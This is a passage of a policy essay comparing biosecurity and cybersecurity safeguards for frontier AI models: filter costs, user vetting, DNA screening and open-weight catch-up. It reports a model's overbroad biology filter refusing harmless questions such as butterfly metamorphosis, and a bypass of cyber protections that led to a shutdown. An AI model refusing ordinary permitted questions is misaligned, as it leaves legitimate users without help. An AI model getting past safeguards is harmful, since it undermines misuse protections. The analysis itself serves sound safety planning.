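How much harm safeguards can prevent also depends on the type of attacker. Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that safeguards on models might stop a lone actor but would not, by themselves, slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme. A developer's biology team therefore works mainly on the part of the risk that Righetti modelled, so his estimate is a better guide to what the team could prevent than one that includes states.

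### What blocking costs legitimate users

Filters on biology have one advantage over filters on hacking because dangerous biology makes up a fairly small part of what people ask about biology. Most questions come from patients, students and scientists who have no need to know how to make a pathogen more harmful. In cybersecurity, the dangerous skill is often one that defenders need, so developers have to weigh the benefits to defenders when they assess a model, as the Frontier Model Forum points out.

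In an invented example, a developer gets a million biology questions a day, ten of them from people planning harm. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless questions turns away about 10,000 of them. Another 100,000 people a day ask for help with finding and exploiting software flaws, and 1,000 of them are criminals. A filter that blocks the whole subject turns away 99,000 people with good reasons to ask. Better engineering can reduce the number of harmless biology questions blocked without letting more attackers through, but turning away fewer of the 99,000 requires finding out who is asking.

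Anthropic's Fable 5 shows that a badly drawn biology filter can block harmless and useful questions. In July 2026, users complained that the model refused to explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly (NDTV Profit, *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly*). Another user asked for the ten biggest unanswered questions in cancer research and got no answer. The model's notice described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now" and said they might also flag routine coding and cybersecurity work.

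In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complained that these filters blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and feared that governments might require such filters for every model. That could slow laboratory research that leads to new treatments. The essay is openly hostile to Anthropic and doesn't measure the harm, but the company's later changes suggest that the complaint about excessive blocking was right.

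Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology filter in August, took advice from experts and updated the filter's training data. According to *Fable 5*, an Italian news report from Punto Informatico, users should now have fewer problems with everyday questions, such as what a laboratory result means, and clinicians should also get more help. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model.

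Anthropic narrowed the filter, which supports the claim that dangerous biology is a limited subject. But virologists and drug designers are among the people who would develop a treatment in a pandemic. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity at Google DeepMind, said in a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. The remaining block affects few users, but it seriously hinders some of them.

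### Letting the right people in

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind try to reduce these drawbacks by vetting users and giving those who pass access to restricted abilities. Vetting should be easier in biology, where many legitimate users work for institutions that already control dangerous materials. Amodei said in June that pharmaceutical companies have their own protocols for this and that AI companies could "piggyback" on them. Guerra cites controls on human genome data as another precedent, since they protect privacy without preventing research.

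Security work has fewer such institutions. Large banks can prove who they are, but many people who find software flaws work alone, and some who most need help are the only computer technician at a school or clinic. Strict vetting will exclude some of these people, but loosening it will let in some criminals. Anthropic's three levels of access for security staff are a reasonable compromise, because someone who only needs to check a company's own code doesn't have to be given the most dangerous abilities.

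Vetting can fail in either field, because someone can steal an approved user's account or an approved user can turn out to be malicious. Filters fail too, and Guerra warns that people will find ways around any single safeguard, including those on closed models. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 after a US government order on 12 June and began to restore access about three weeks later. Punto Informatico attributes the shutdown to Amazon's discovery of a way around the model's cyber protections. If that is right, one gap in a cyber filter left every user without the model for weeks, including those who only wanted help with biology.

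Anthropic already has an automated system for attacking its biological and chemical filters, so another tester looking for the same kind of weakness will probably find fewer than the first ones did. The company could adapt the system to test its cyber filters, which might make a small cyber team unusually productive. A developer without such a system might still gain more from a biology tester than from a cyber tester.

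### Whether AI helps the defenders

Some of the case for putting biology first overstates how much AI helps cyber defenders and understates how much it helps defenders against a pandemic. It rests on the assumption that AI helps cyber defenders as much as attackers, while pandemic defenders gain little.

| Defence | What AI can speed up | What remains slow |
|---|---|---|
| Patching software | Finding flaws and writing repairs | Testing repairs and installing them on old systems |
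| Vaccines and drugs | Designing candidates | Trials, manufacture and delivery |
| Pathogen surveillance | Spotting unusual patterns and tracing their source | Collecting samples and linking separate systems |
| DNA synthesis screening | Recognising disguised or redesigned sequences | Getting every supplier to check its orders |

In cybersecurity, AI can find software flaws faster than people can, and a repair that works on one computer usually works on millions. But a repair only helps once someone installs it. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched about two months earlier. WannaCry made news around the world, yet six weeks later NotPetya still spread partly through the same flaw. Hospitals and factories often run equipment for a decade or more and can't easily switch it off to update it. Some of it no longer receives updates.

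Finding software flaws faster can make slow patching more dangerous for a while. Publishing a fix helps attackers work out what was wrong, and AI may help them build an attack before slow organisations have updated. AI therefore helps a company that patches within hours far more than one that patches once a year, and it might leave the second company worse off.

AI clearly helps biological defenders. Axios reports that in August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. The proportion of designed proteins that work rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half in 2025, according to the War on the Rocks article, whose author expects AI tools for biology to deliver cures before harms. CGSR (2026), a workshop report from the Center for Global Security Research, adds that AI can help detect an attack and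 identify who carried it out. It finds that the technologies for a strong defence are now largely available but that nobody has yet combined them into one system.

AI mostly speeds up the steps of vaccine development that were already fast. In January 2020, Moderna settled on its COVID-19 vaccine design within days of the virus's genome becoming public, but the first authorised vaccines did not reach people outside trials until December. Cutting the design time to zero would have saved only days out of those eleven months. AI could save more time if it helped researchers prepare vaccines against whole families of viruses in advance, or choose candidates less likely to fail in trials.

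*Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a blog post, summarises a 2025 RAND report by Aveggio and colleagues, which concluded that biology currently favours the attacker. The post describes the same imbalance in cyber, where an attacker needs only one gap and a defender has to close them all. The important difference between the fields is timing. Cyber defenders can use a new model to repair software before an attack and check that the repair works. Much of the help that AI gives against a pandemic comes after people have started to fall ill, and deaths cannot be reversed.

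### Screening DNA and the other layers

The main biological defence that works before an attack is synthesis screening, in which suppliers check DNA orders and customers. The War on the Rocks article calls DNA synthesis the clearest point of intervention because DNA is the only item an attacker would buy that indicates a particular virus. The other materials have routine uses around the world.

On 5 November 2026 the White House strengthened US rules with a policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. The suppliers must check customers' identities and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must not run a job unless an approved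 screening system has authorised it. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect only in October 2027 and doesn't cover laboratories, companies or individuals without federal funding, so a supplier that sells only to private customers can still skip the checks. Two bills in Congress could close this gap. The Senate version would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Suppliers abroad might follow even without a treaty. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American conditions for market access could spread screening to other countries.

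If screening by suppliers works, it will reduce the value of an extra biology team at a developer. A filter that stopped half of all attackers would prevent half of the harm if nothing else stood in their way, but only a tenth of the original harm if suppliers would have stopped 80% of the attackers anyway. The fall in the forecasters' estimate from 1.5% to 0.4% a year also depends partly on screening. Until October 2027, however, the filters have to make up for weak screening.

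In August, RAND (2026) published the most developed plan for combining these defences. It proposes nine measures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, through safeguards for open models and vetted access to sensitive ones. One expands screening of products and customers. Three aim to deter attackers through early warning, identification of those responsible, and rapid response to outbreaks. The last two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs among companies and governments.

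The plan uses several barriers, so an attacker who gets past one should meet another. Someone with few resources may give up if they can't get information or materials. States can get around those barriers, so RAND relies more on convincing them that an attack would fail or be traced to them. A strong public health system can deter attacks in this way, as well as treat patients.

Sharing warning signs with other companies may be the most useful next step for a developer that already has good filters. A person might ask one company's model an odd question, ask another company's model a second, and then order materials from two suppliers. Each action looks harmless alone. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* relays RAND's argument that the pattern becomes visible only when someone combines the records, which no single company can do.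 Sharing would make every other layer of defense more useful, which another filter would not, but it also requires companies to disclose information about customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

RAND warns that some of the plan's measures will take years and that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone. The report focuses on events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, as Guerra discussed in a podcast interview with RAND (2026), so it doesn't show how well the measures would work against smaller attacks. It also doesn't compare biological risks with cyber risks.

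A frontier developer could do some of this work, mainly on access and monitoring, but DNA suppliers, health agencies and governments would have to do most of the rest. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, a 2026 article on securing AI in biology, lists rewards for people who find flaws in safeguards, which a developer can offer, alongside better disease surveillance and enforcement of existing controls on equipment, which it can't provide by itself. So the strongest argument for spending more on biosecurity often favors spending it outside AI companies.

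### What open-weight models leave to protect

Guerra and her colleagues tested several open-weight models and found their abilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. In RAND's interview, she says that removing their safeguards was trivial, cheap and within reach of many capable actors. She adds that getting information from a model is only a small step towards an attack.

Her team's finding suggests that the lag in biology is now small, though she doesn't give it in months. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in general ability by about three months on average. That estimate is a year old, and the gap may differ by subject.

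One developer can prevent much less harm when open-weight models catch up quickly. Suppose a new model would add $100 billion a year of expected harm, its filters stop half of that, and an equally capable open-weight model appears three months later. The filters then prevent about $12.5 billion in total, rather than $50 billion every year. Filters on the developer's next model would again prevent harm until open models catch up, but only harm from capabilities that open models lack.

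A three-month delay is probably worth more in cyber than in biology. During that time, defenders can use the closed model to find and repair flaws that the open one would later expose, and any repairs they make will still help after the delay ends. Biological defenders can't develop, test and distribute a vaccine in three months, but they can benefit from a delay long enough for screening to improve. Even a short delay prevents whatever attacks would have happened during it.

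Anthropic and its rivals could change this by persuading other developers not to publish models above a certain level of ability, or to make safeguards harder to remove. Guerra says some researchers are working on tamper-resistant safeguards, but it is unclear whether they will succeed. If they do, the safeguards would protect against both kinds of misuse, so a team working on them might do more good than one assigned to either field.

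### Who else is paying

Cyber defence has a large market, with about $100 billion a year spent on prevention worldwide, according to Lukosiute and colleagues. A bank that improves its security keeps most of the benefit, so it has good reason to pay. A country that prevents a pandemic also protects other countries, but it can't charge them for it. Economists call such a benefit a *public good* and expect people to spend too little on it because everyone hopes someone else will pay.

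If returns fall as spending rises, another $5 million probably buys more protection in biology than in a field that already spends $100 billion. The government and company money promised to the United Kingdom's AI Biosecurity Lab is tiny by comparison. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center, writing before the new American screening policy, described outbreak detection as too reactive and safeguards on frontier models as mostly voluntary. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* calls on the United States to invest in surveillance, medical countermeasures and screening that use AI, which also suggests that the present effort is too small.

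But the $100 billion buys things such as antivirus software and security staff. It doesn't let an outsider change the filters on a developer's model or decide who gets the model first. Those tasks can be neglected even in a well-funded field, so the director should count the people at the company who already do them. If forty people at a developer work on biology filters and three work on cyber filters, the size of the antivirus market is no reason to hire another person for biology filters.

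Private spending also leaves gaps in cybersecurity, because protection against a worm is partly a public good. A company has less reason to protect its customers and suppliers than to protect itself. About four fifths of the NotPetya losses that Crosignani and colleagues measured fell on customers of the infected companies, and those customers could not have prevented the losses by improving their own security.

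### The defenders who are hard to reach

Critics of putting biological risk first can add that average figures for cyber defence could hide a growing danger to hospitals, small firms, local governments and poorer countries. These have little money for defence and may gain less from AI than banks and technology companies do.

Only before releasing a model can a developer give these defenders a head start, which the market can't provide, by sharing the model with the people who maintain widely used software, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Once the model is public, attackers and defenders start on the same day, but only defenders have to test their fixes on equipment such as a hospital's scanners before installing them. Timing also matters in Meta's safety framework, where one cyber threshold, reproduced by the Frontier Model Forum, concerns models that find and exploit critical flaws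 "before defenders can find and patch them".

Early access to the model helps a clinic only if the clinic uses the repaired software and installs the update. A cyber team that hands the model to a few large companies would mostly help organisations that were already well defended. It would do more good by working with the makers of medical devices, the maintainers of free software that thousands of small firms use, and the national agencies that support hospitals. This work is slow, so it has to start months before the release date.

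The fourth premise is therefore plausible for a developer whose biology filters are still weak, because better filters can stop some lone attackers with only modest inconvenience to most users, and outside defences remain incomplete. It is much less plausible for a developer that already has strong filters and automated tests of them, and is about to release a model that is better at hacking than anything available. For that developer, another team would probably remove a larger share of the cyber risk than of the biological risk, though how much larger is uncertain. A director who expects very deadly epidemics, and so accepts the $440 billion estimate, would need to believe that the share was at least four times as large before choosing cyber.
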